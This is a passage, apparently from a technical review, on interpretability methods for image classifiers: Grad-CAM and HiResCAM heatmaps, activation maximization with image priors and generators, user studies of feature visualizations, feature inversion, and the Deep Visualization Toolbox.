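$$H_c(i,j)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the example, this correctly gives 4 at the top left and zero elsewhere. For any network that ends in one fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values at the last convolutional layer add up to the class score minus its bias.

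Draelos and Carin accept that Grad-CAM, unlike Guided Grad-CAM, passes tests that randomize the network's weights. These tests can't detect the error in the example, because the Grad-CAM map depends on the weights but still shows the evidence in the wrong place.

The error can matter in practice. When applied to a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. In a photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, although the network had also used other parts of the image.

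In Grad-CAM's defense, many common networks don't have this problem. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets normally end in average pooling and one linear layer, where CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map apart from scale. Draelos and Carin had to remove the average pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods. But Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for networks without that ending, such as VGG-16. Draelos and Carin concede that HiResCAM has no guarantee for these networks either, because several fully connected layers follow the maps.

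In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested a network of this kind. They modified VGG-16 so that its fully connected layers received nothing from the lower nine rows of the last 14 × 14 maps, which meant that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network's top-5 accuracy was still 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

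They then made 100 images by joining the upper part of one animal photograph to a 54-pixel strip from another photograph of the same kind of animal. They made another 100 with an image generator, each showing one animal on top of another. For each heatmap, they divided the magnitude of the values in the unseen strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) by that of the whole map. The ratio should be zero, and a uniform heatmap would have a ratio of about 0.49.

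Grad-CAM's average ratios were 0.227 and 0.216 on the two sets of images. Grad-CAM++, a later variant, did worse, with 0.288 and 0.285. The explanation is the same as in the small example. A feature map that detects the animal is active in both parts of the image, and Grad-CAM gives both parts the same weight. The test is particularly hard because the unseen strip contains an animal of the same kind, but photographs with two dogs are fairly common.

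Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM values in the unseen area are positive on average in a small untrained network. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ReLU guarantees a positive average. With random weights, the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

HiResCAM had a ratio of zero in the experiment, but it made the opposite error of leaving out pixels that the network used. Its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% was invisible to the network. The network saw the pixels in between through units higher up in the grid, whose receptive fields extend downwards. HiResCAM assigned the evidence to the right units, but enlarging the grid put it in the wrong part of the photograph. CAM has the same limitation.

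For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend a network built for CAM, or HiResCAM with a network that ends in one fully connected layer, so the choice of network depends partly on the need for explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn of the same trade-off in the field as a whole, where explanations of an already trained model may not follow its true reasoning, but building explainability into the design can reduce accuracy. AlexNet lost accuracy in this way when it was adapted for CAM.

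### What localization scores reward

Many later methods tried to make CAM's heatmaps cover more of the object, and reported lower localization errors. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that researchers had used object locations to choose settings and select models, although the task is supposed to allow only image labels. When Choe and colleagues limited the use of locations to a small set of images separate from the test set, the five most recent methods showed no major improvement over CAM. Training a model directly on the same few locations worked better than any of the existing methods.

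A longer version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), argues that image labels alone don't define the task properly. In Oquab and colleagues' baseball example, a network that recognizes the field fits the labels about as well as one that recognizes the glove.

*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers were still using hand-drawn boxes from the test set to decide how bright a pixel must be to count as part of the object. Murtaza and colleagues found that localization became significantly worse without hand-drawn boxes for this step and for choosing the model, but that automatically generated boxes could replace them with comparable results.

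Even a fair localization test doesn't measure whether a heatmap explains the network. In Draelos and Carin's example, a network recognizes trains by their tracks, so a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and gets a low score. In their experiments with a ResNet, Grad-CAM overlapped with the objects slightly more than HiResCAM (31.8% to 29.1%), although only HiResCAM was exact for that network.

Human raters also favoured Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin showed Mechanical Turk workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 photograph-class pairs. For most classes, workers more often found Grad-CAM's highlighted area bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers chose Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% chose HiResCAM.

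A localization score may reveal little about the evidence for a class. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every derivative in Grad-CAM with its absolute value, a feature that counted against the class brightened the heatmap as much as one that counted for it, yet the localization error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. They note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so highlighting the wrong class's evidence rarely increases the error.

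## Generating an image that a class score prefers

All the heatmaps described so far start from a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues also used activation maximization, which creates an image without a photograph by changing the pixels step by step until a class score is high. With so few constraints, the search finds images that look like nothing in particular, so researchers steer it towards natural-looking ones. A viewer then has to work out how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the steering.

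### Climbing the gradient of a class score

For class $c$, Simonyan and colleagues look for

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\|I\|_2^2,$$

where $\|I\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large values count against the image. With a step size of $\eta$, each step changes the image by

$$I\leftarrow I+\eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}-2\lambda I\right).$$

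The search starts from an image of zeros. The network learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represents that average. Simonyan and colleagues add the average back at the end to display the result.

Without the penalty, a linear classifier's score $w^{\top}I+b$ grows without limit as the contrast of the image increases. With it, the search stops at $I=w/2\lambda$, where the gradient $w-2\lambda I$ is zero. For $w=(2,-1)$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the image is (2, −1), and doubling $\lambda$ halves it to (1, −0.5). The penalty therefore limits the contrast of the image without changing its pattern, which comes from the weights. In a deep network, the penalty can also change the pattern, because different ReLUs are active at different contrasts.

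Simonyan and colleagues maximize the score and not the softmax probability, which can rise just because other scores fall. The gradient of its logarithm shows how this would affect the search:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial I}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}-\sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}.$$

The sum pushes the image away from classes that currently have a high probability. The whole expression also shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1, so the search stalls even if the image is still unclear. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing the probability and found the results less visually prominent.

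In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recommend using the probability or its logarithm to show what is unique to a class, because an image with a high score for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. The choice between score and probability depends on whether the researcher wants to see what raises the score or what distinguishes the class from similar ones.

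### Repeated parts

Simonyan and colleagues generated images that are recognizable with the label beside them but don't look like photographs. They note that a single image combines different aspects of a class's appearance. For example, an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper rather than one whole pepper.

One explanation is that the network has learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, because these are enough to recognize a pepper. Another is that the search works on individual pixels and can raise the score more easily by adding another patch of skin than by assembling a whole vegetable. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives some support to the second explanation. It restricts the later steps of the search to the centre of the image, which leaves far fewer duplicated fragments. The number of copies therefore depends at least partly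 on the procedure and isn't good evidence that the network ignores an object's overall shape.

### Hand-designed priors

Without a constraint, the search usually produces fine-grained noise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports confidence above 99.99% for unrecognizable images made this way. Researchers therefore add an image prior, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image similar to natural images. The squared penalty is a weak prior because it limits large pixel values but allows any pattern.

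Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer a tentative hypothesis about the cause of the noise. In the first layer of their network, which is nearly identical to AlexNet, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that combines both probably needs larger weights for the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies the returning signal by these weights, so the gradient changes fine detail more than coarse shapes.

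Their method alternates a gradient step with an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x\leftarrow r\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit. They use four such operations. Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, which has the same effect as the squared penalty. Blurring removes fine patterns, as does a penalty on total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, which other researchers use.

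The other two operations set unimportant pixels to zero so that the image shows only the main object. One removes the pixels with the smallest values, and the other removes those that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would take more than 51,000 forward passes, one for each of the 227 × 227 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues instead approximate it by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by the derivative of the activation with respect to that value, adding the products and taking the absolute value.

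To choose the strengths, they tried 300 random combinations, looked at the resulting images, and kept four combinations that complemented one another. The table gives the settings, with blur applied every fourth step.

| Character of the images | Decay per step | Blur width | Smallest pixels removed | Least contributing pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, important regions only | none | 0.5 | 50% | none |
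| Fine patterns | 30% | none | 20% | none |
| Coarse patterns | 0.01% | 1.0 | none | none |
| Not described separately | none | 0.5 | none | 90% |

They considered the third combination the best and used it for most of their pictures. All four combinations are settings for the same network, so whether a gorilla appears as fine lines or broad shapes depends on which one the researcher chooses.

Yosinski and colleagues write that a viewer can guess the class from a set of images in nearly every case. This is their own impression, and they chose the settings and most of the printed class images for ease of interpretation. But they guarded against selective reporting by also printing one image for every feature map in the five convolutional layers, all made with the same settings.

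Some of their beetle images have structure that spans more than 100 pixels. They conclude that the network's weights encode some of an object's overall shape, such as a jaguar's four legs as well as its spots. Their weak priors make this argument more convincing, because decay and blurring can smooth an image but contain no information about a beetle's shape. That information must come from the classifier.

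### Searching a generator's code instead of pixels

A stronger prior can be learned from photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a second network, called a generator, to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The code has the same format as the 4,096 outputs of CaffeNet's sixth layer, its first fully connected layer.

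The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from these outputs. Its training rewarded images that were close to the original photograph and that produced similar features in CaffeNet. It also rewarded images that another network, the discriminator, classified as real photographs.

To visualize a unit, Nguyen and colleagues leave the generator and the classifier fixed and search for the code

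$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; a\big(G(y)\big)-\lambda\|y\|,$$

where $G(y)$ is the generated image and $a$ is the unit's activation. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the image and then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search can alter a whole object in one step. They use a small penalty, $\lambda=0.005$, and keep each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs.

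The resulting candles and table lamps look almost real, but Nguyen and colleagues used random search to choose the penalty, number of steps and step size that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded to an image and how recognizable the image was.

They also tried generators that reconstruct photographs from other layers. Codes for a fully connected layer produced whole objects, while codes for convolutional layers produced repeated fragments. They explain that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search has to adjust many areas independently, without settling overall features such as whether the picture contains one robin or four. CaffeNet was the classifier in every case, so whether its "robin" score produces a whole bird or scattered pieces depends heavily on the generator.

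### What comes from the classifier and what from the prior

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe the search in terms of probabilities, which separates the two influences. Leaving out a random term that adds variety, each step is

$$x\leftarrow x+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial\log p(c\mid x)}{\partial x}+\epsilon_2\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The first derivative, from the classifier, raises the probability of class $c$. The second, from the prior, makes the image look more natural. The researcher chooses $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. If $\epsilon_2$ is zero, the image may be unrecognizable noise. If it is very large, the image may be convincing but reveal little about the classifier.

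An image generated to have a high "lawn mower" score may contain grass. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the unit responds to grass, which a photograph of a mower on a lawn can't establish. This inference is reasonable when the prior is weak, because the search is unlikely to add grass unless grass raises the score. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass just because the two usually appear together. Better priors therefore make the images easier to recognize but weaken the evidence that the unit responds to what they show.

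Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator biases the images it produces. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. The altered images were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The unchanged generator had never been trained to reproduce such images, but it still produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details for the altered classes. Its images for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

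The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when the classifier scores them highly. But when an image looks natural, the classifier isn't necessarily the reason. In this experiment, each classifier had to distinguish ordinary photographs from altered ones, so it had to learn whether an object was whole or in pieces. An ordinary ImageNet classifier is never trained on cut-up objects, and it might give a lamp in pieces just as high a "table lamp" score as a whole one. If so, the generator could be the reason the lamp in the image is whole.

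In another control, Nguyen and colleagues examined classes whose generated images showed no complete, typical view, such as a school bus cut off at the side. They moved the typical photographs of five such classes into new classes and retrained the network. The generated images for the new classes then showed whole buses and standing terriers. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terrier photographs had been typical views, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose generated images usually came out well. The training photographs therefore seem to explain many of the untypical images, but not all. Cups and joysticks had almost the same share of typical photographs (18% and 19%), but only the generated joystick images often showed a typical view.

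Some results suggest that the generator is limited. It produced poor animal faces, although an earlier method with hand-designed priors showed them for the same units. Its images also got worse when the classifier was GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, both more accurate than CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these networks differ too much from the one the generator was trained on, or that their depth weakens the gradient. In either case, a poor image doesn't mean the classifier has learned less.

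The problem persists in current work. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesizes images for features inside a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. For one feature, the synthesized images clearly showed a human figure at two stages of this process, but at another they were plain and resembled the prior.

### Testing whether the images help people

Even a recognizable image may not help people predict what a unit will do. Researchers began to measure this only after 2016, using a later method described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah and Schubert, 2017). The method shifts, rotates and scales the image slightly between steps so that the pattern doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. The two main studies applied it to feature maps in GoogLeNet.

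Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs produced an extremely high activation; the other produced an extremely low one. With synthesized references, ten participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time (± two standard errors). With natural photographs, they were right 92 ± 2% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance.

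In an experiment, 23 other participants scored 72 ± 4% with synthesized images and 91 ± 3% with natural ones under the same conditions. With a single reference image, they scored 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did not score significantly higher on feature maps picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

Natural reference images have an advantage because participants are also judging natural photographs and may succeed by matching similar ones. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That justifies the test, but the test can't show whether participants understood what caused the activation.

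Comments on this study led the group to design another. A photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the face, while a synthesized image might isolate the part that causes the activation. If so, synthesized images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a 90-pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

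Each of the five conditions had 50 crowdworkers. Accuracy was 67 ± 4% with synthesized references and 60 ± 3% with none. It was 66 to 67% with natural photographs, with a mixture of natural and synthesized images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A participant with no references who always chose the copy in which the square hid less of the main object would have been right 63% of the time.

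The synthesized images therefore helped a little, but showed no advantage in isolating causes. The square may have been too crude to reveal one, since it covers about 16% of a 224-pixel image. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that in GoogLeNet, images synthesized for last-layer units activate very different paths through most of the network than natural images do. Synthesized images may therefore be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, which could explain the weak results.

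Later studies have used versions of the covering test to compare methods of synthesis. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced one such method, MACO, and tested it on class scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports results from 174 participants, who saw images from MACO, images from the 2017 method or no images. The type of visualization significantly affected how often they chose correctly, but no group saw natural photographs, so the study can't show whether newer synthetic images help people as much as photographs do. *VITAL* (2025) also compared visualization methods by asking people to predict the effect of covering parts of an image.

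None of these results directly measures the images from 2013 to 2016. Simonyan and colleagues' images would probably do no better than the clearer ones from 2017. It is harder to predict how well generator-based images would do, because they look more like the natural photographs that worked best in 2020, but some of that resemblance comes from the generator.

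## Reconstructing an image from its features

Nguyen and colleagues could train their generator only because the 4,096 outputs of CaffeNet's sixth layer retain a lot of information about the original photograph. To find out how much each layer retains, feature inversion takes the numbers that the layer computes for a photograph and searches for an image that produces the same numbers. The reconstructions can be surprisingly faithful, even from late layers, but the classifier may not use all the detail they show.

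### Why many images fit

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that a layer computes for image $x$. Given the features $\Phi_0=\Phi(x_0)$ of a photograph $x_0$, the problem is to find an image $x$ with $\Phi(x)=\Phi_0$. The photograph is one solution, but rarely the only one, because ReLUs and pooling discard information.

Suppose a layer outputs only the larger of two pixel values. An output of 3 could come from (3, 0), (3, 2), (0, 3) or many other pairs. These pairs differ in which pixel is brighter and in the value of the darker one, so the layer is invariant to both. The layer retains only the brighter pixel's value, which is 3 in every pair.

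If two images have exactly the same features in one layer, the later layers produce the same output for both, because they receive only those features. Differences between images reconstructed from the same features are therefore good evidence of what the network discards.

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) starts from random noise and reconstructs a photograph using only one layer's features and a general preference for natural-looking images. The result is evidence of how much of the photograph's layout those features preserve, which a deconvnet picture can't provide because the pooling switches supply part of the layout.

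### Searching for a matching image

Their method looks for the image $x$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda_\alpha\|x\|_\alpha^\alpha+\lambda_V\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

At every layer, the first term is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the features of $x$ are zero. The constant $\sigma$ is the average magnitude of a natural image, so that $x$ has a magnitude of about 1. The second term adds up the pixel values raised to the power $\alpha=6$, which penalizes extreme values much more than ordinary ones.

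The third term is total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. With the usual exponent, $\beta=1$, an increase in brightness of 10 along a row of pixels adds 10 to the penalty, whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 1. The reconstructed image then tends to have isolated spikes at the positions that the network samples. Mahendran and Vedaldi use $\beta=2$, which raises the penalty for the single step to 100 but leaves the total for the ten small steps at 10. This removes the spikes but also blurs real edges.

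The search uses gradient descent with momentum. If $E$ is the whole expression and $\eta_t$ the step size, the updates are

$$\mu_{t+1}=0.9\,\mu_t-\eta_t\nabla E(x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\mu_t.$$

The vector $\mu$ accumulates recent gradients, so the image keeps moving in the directions those gradients share. After a few hundred steps, the program divides the step size by ten and continues until the image stops changing noticeably.

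### Comparison with hand-designed features

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested the method on HOG and SIFT, two hand-designed descriptions of images that record how strongly edges run in each direction within small squares. They rewrote both as convolutional networks to compute the gradients. For HOG, they could compare their results with those of HOGgle, an earlier program trained to reconstruct images from HOG features.

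They measure error as the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, divided by the average distance between the features of different test photographs. The table gives this error in percent, averaged over 100 photographs, together with the revised figures from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*.

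| Features | Inversion method | Error, 2014 | Error, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgle | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| HOG | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 28.1 | 36.6 |
| HOG, edges shared between neighbouring directions | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| SIFT | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 10.9 | 9.4 |

The reconstruction errors reported for AlexNet in 2014 ranged from 8.5% to 25.7% across its layers, so a deep network was not much harder to invert than HOG.

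The advantage of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method over HOGgle depends on the measure. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) compared pixels instead of features and found normalized errors of 0.61 for HOGgle, 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method and 0.24 for their own. Each group did best on the error its own method minimizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi defend comparing features because someone studying invariance wants images that differ from the original but have the same features. However, a low feature error doesn't mean that the reconstruction looks like the photograph.

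### From photographs to scrambled parts

Images reconstructed from AlexNet's convolutional layers were all recognizable copies of the photograph, but they became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were arrangements of similar parts. For a photograph of a flamingo, the last layers produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and scales. The last layer, with only 1,000 numbers, had the lowest feature error (8.5%), although its images were among the least faithful.

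The reconstruction's features never match the photograph's exactly, so in their 2016 paper Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the remaining error matters. With suitable settings, the network gave the reconstruction the same label as the photograph in more than 80% of cases for most layers. They also ran the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. The errors varied little except with the strongest smoothing, which they used for the deepest layers. The differences between reconstructions therefore probably come from the network's invariances rather than failed searches. They conclude that the deepest layers treat the original and a scramble of its parts as equivalent, and the matching labels support this, at least for classification.

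The appearance of the reconstructions depends heavily on the penalties. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the smoothing, the features still matched very well, but the images barely resembled natural ones. In a small study, 13 people found images with at least some smoothing easier to interpret for all four layers tested, and strong smoothing helped most in the deepest layer. The smooth flamingos are therefore easily interpreted examples from a much larger set of images that match the features.

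### Training a decoder to predict the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, a decoder, to predict photographs from AlexNet's features. The decoder $f$ minimizes the average squared pixel error over ImageNet's training photographs, and the best possible prediction under this rule is

$$\hat f(\phi_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[x\mid\Phi(x)=\phi_0\big],$$

the average of all natural images with the features $\phi_0$, weighted by how common they are.

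This average is blurred wherever the images disagree. If (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally common in the two-pixel example, the decoder predicts (1.5, 1.5). Its larger value is 1.5 instead of 3, so the prediction doesn't solve the original problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that an average may be less useful than separate solutions for studying what a layer leaves undetermined. But the blur indicates how much is undetermined, and the features determine whatever stays sharp.

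A decoder reconstructs an image in a single forward pass, taking about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search. But each layer needs its own decoder, which must first be trained with 15 to 60 passes through the training data. Decoders also work for features that have no usable gradient.

### Colour, position and the small probabilities

The images that the decoders reconstructed from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, though those from deeper layers had less fine detail. The pixel error roughly doubled from the fifth convolutional layer to the first fully connected layer. Even the images reconstructed from the class scores had approximately the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places.

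Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the higher layers had lost both colour and position. The two results are compatible if these properties affect the features only slightly. A search that accepts an approximate match may then fail to recover them, while a decoder trained on pixel error can learn to use even small differences in the features.

The decoder can also supply colours that the features don't contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on HOG features from greyscale photographs, the reconstructions often had correctly coloured grass, trees and sky. People sometimes stayed grey, and some colours were wrong. A green lawn in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the layer recorded green.

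Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the colour of a red apple to green and to blue, and found that the decoder could recover the colour from the class scores alone. It could not have recovered the blue just from knowing what apples usually look like.

They also reconstructed the apple from only the five largest class scores, and then from the other 995. The image depended mostly on the 995. They concluded that the small probabilities of unlikely classes carry more information about the photograph than the prediction. Comparing 5 numbers with 995 favours this conclusion, but the result is still striking because small changes in those 995 scores would not change the network's top five answers.

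When Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the nonzero outputs of the sixth layer with one constant, the reconstruction barely changed. Nearly all the recoverable information therefore lay in which units were active.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder to reproduce photographs, and reconstruction from the fifth convolutional layer became almost perfect. The layer is therefore large enough to hold the detail that AlexNet normally loses because it is trained only to classify images.

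### Reconstructions from untrained networks

If training causes the loss, an untrained network might be easier to invert. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) recovered photographs from the convolutional layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer network, more accurately with random weights than with trained ones. For their main results they chose, layer by layer, the random weights that best reconstructed one reference image, but on an example photograph, weights drawn without this selection also did better than the trained ones. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same advantage for random weights when using trained decoders, with a wider gap in deeper layers.

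A faithful reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. The same caution applies to simpler ways of extracting information from features. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used the features of a vision transformer to estimate how far away things are, and found that the error was only 23% lower with trained weights than with random ones.

A reconstruction may be poor because the features lack information or because the search failed to recover it. He et al. used no smoothing penalty and could rarely recover even outlines from the trained network's last pooling layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi used such a penalty and recovered a recognizable fox from similarly deep layers of VGG-16.

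### Information that the network does not use

Researchers still use inversion to compare image features. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) call reconstruction quality a direct measure of how much information the features preserve. They trained decoders for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two networks of the same design that turn images into features for other programs. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions, which is good evidence that they retain more information that a decoder can recover. *VFMF* (2025) makes a similar comparison to check how much detail remains after a network's features are compressed.

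In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) define what features represent as the information that can be recovered from them. They added so much noise to features from VGG-19's lower and middle layers that the correlation with the originals fell to about 0.3, and could still reconstruct the photographs accurately. The features are evidently very redundant. But under this definition, features represent any recoverable information, even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

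A network can preserve all the information in an image but use very little of it for classification. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier whose input can be recovered exactly from its last layer. That layer has as many numbers as the image, but only 1,000 of them serve as class scores, and the rest do not affect the classification. The classifier's top-1 error was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%.

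Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one photograph with the numbers from another that the network did not use for classification, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. Nearly everything a viewer would recognize in the image therefore came from the unused numbers. A gradient search produced similar, though approximate, results for an ordinary ResNet-152.

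Dosovitskiy and Brox's results are compatible with this. In ordinary photographs, colour and layout correlate with the class scores, so a decoder trained on such photographs can infer them from the scores, even though the scores don't determine colour and layout for every possible image.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the features and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. In the final layers, a simple classifier could predict the count with over 90% accuracy from the features of a patch containing a shape. But when they replaced those features with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the last layer this is unavoidable, because the answer depends on a separate summary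 vector.

The middle layers showed the opposite pattern. The simple classifier predicted the count less accurately from these layers, but replacing a shape's features there could change the network's answer from 1 to 2. The amount of recoverable information can therefore understate or overstate a layer's influence. Huang and Chang tested one network on artificial images and used 20 pairs for the replacements.

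*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar mismatch in small networks that process sequences of brackets. The nesting depth of the brackets was easy to read from the features, yet removing that information had almost no effect on performance. But blocking a single connection that tracked the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

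## Watching units respond live: interactive toolboxes

The pictures described so far are fixed, so someone who suspects that a unit also responds to something else can't use them to test the idea. In 2015 Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a free program that shows a network's activations while the user moves objects in front of a webcam. By trying different objects, users can more easily catch wrong guesses about what a unit responds to.

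### What the user sees

The toolbox grew out of *Playing with Convnets*, a demonstration by Yosinski and Lipson at NIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2014. They connected a camera to a trained network and let audience members watch the activations they caused.

The input is either a webcam feed or an image file. The user picks a layer, and the program draws each channel in that layer as a small grey picture. For the fifth convolutional layer, this gives 256 pictures of 13 × 13 units, tiled in a 16 × 16 grid. The order of the tiles is arbitrary, but positions within a tile match positions in the image, so activity in the upper left of a tile means that the channel is responding to something in the upper left of the image.

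Selecting a channel enlarges its tile and shows its deconvnet projection for the current image. Beside these, the toolbox shows the nine training images that most activated the channel, their deconvnet projections, and nine images synthesized with the priors that Yosinski and colleagues designed.

The toolbox runs only the forward and backward passes live because the other pictures take too long to compute, according to its manual, which appears in *DeepVis Toolbox*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. Searching 1.3 million training images for the nine that most activate each unit took 40 hours. The toolbox therefore comes with saved pictures for one network, a close relative of AlexNet with a top-5 error of 20.1%, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Users who load their own network can watch its activations immediately, but they have to generate the other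 pictures themselves.

### Inspecting a face detector

Channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer is the best-known example. The nine training images that activate it most strongly all show human faces, so a reasonable first guess is that it detects faces. ImageNet has no "face" category, though many of its photographs contain faces.

A user can test this guess at the webcam by moving closer, turning her head or changing the light. Yosinski and colleagues report that the channel keeps responding through changes in scale, pose, lighting and surroundings, so it is unlikely to depend on a particular face size or on something that happened to be behind the faces in the training images.

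The next step is to test the guess "human faces" with images it excludes. The channel also responds to a cat's face and to the faces in a photograph of lions, so the revised guess is "faces of people and animals". A viewer could not have inferred this from the nine training images, because none of them shows an animal.

The revised guess also needs testing, for example by covering the eyes, turning the face upside down or holding up a dinner plate. The examples that Yosinski and colleagues print for this channel are all real faces, so they show the breadth of its response more clearly than its limits.

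The scene with the cat also exposed a mistake that fixed figures would have hidden. Channel 2 of the same layer responds most strongly to dog faces, which appear in all nine of its top images. But the cat was near a blanket with a flower pattern, and the channel responded to the flowers. This refutes the claim that the channel responds only to dog faces, which more images of dogs could not have confirmed. The synthesized images partly reveal the response to flowers, but the top nine photographs and their deconvnet projections contain no flowers.

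### Specialized channels and unsteady predictions

Yosinski and colleagues found channels in the fourth and fifth layers that respond to text, flowers, fruit and faces. They were surprised at how "local" these layers seemed, meaning that single channels correspond to recognizable things. In a distributed code, by contrast, each thing corresponds to a combination of channels. Suppose three channels have to distinguish faces, text and flowers:

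| Input | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Face | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Text | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Flower | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

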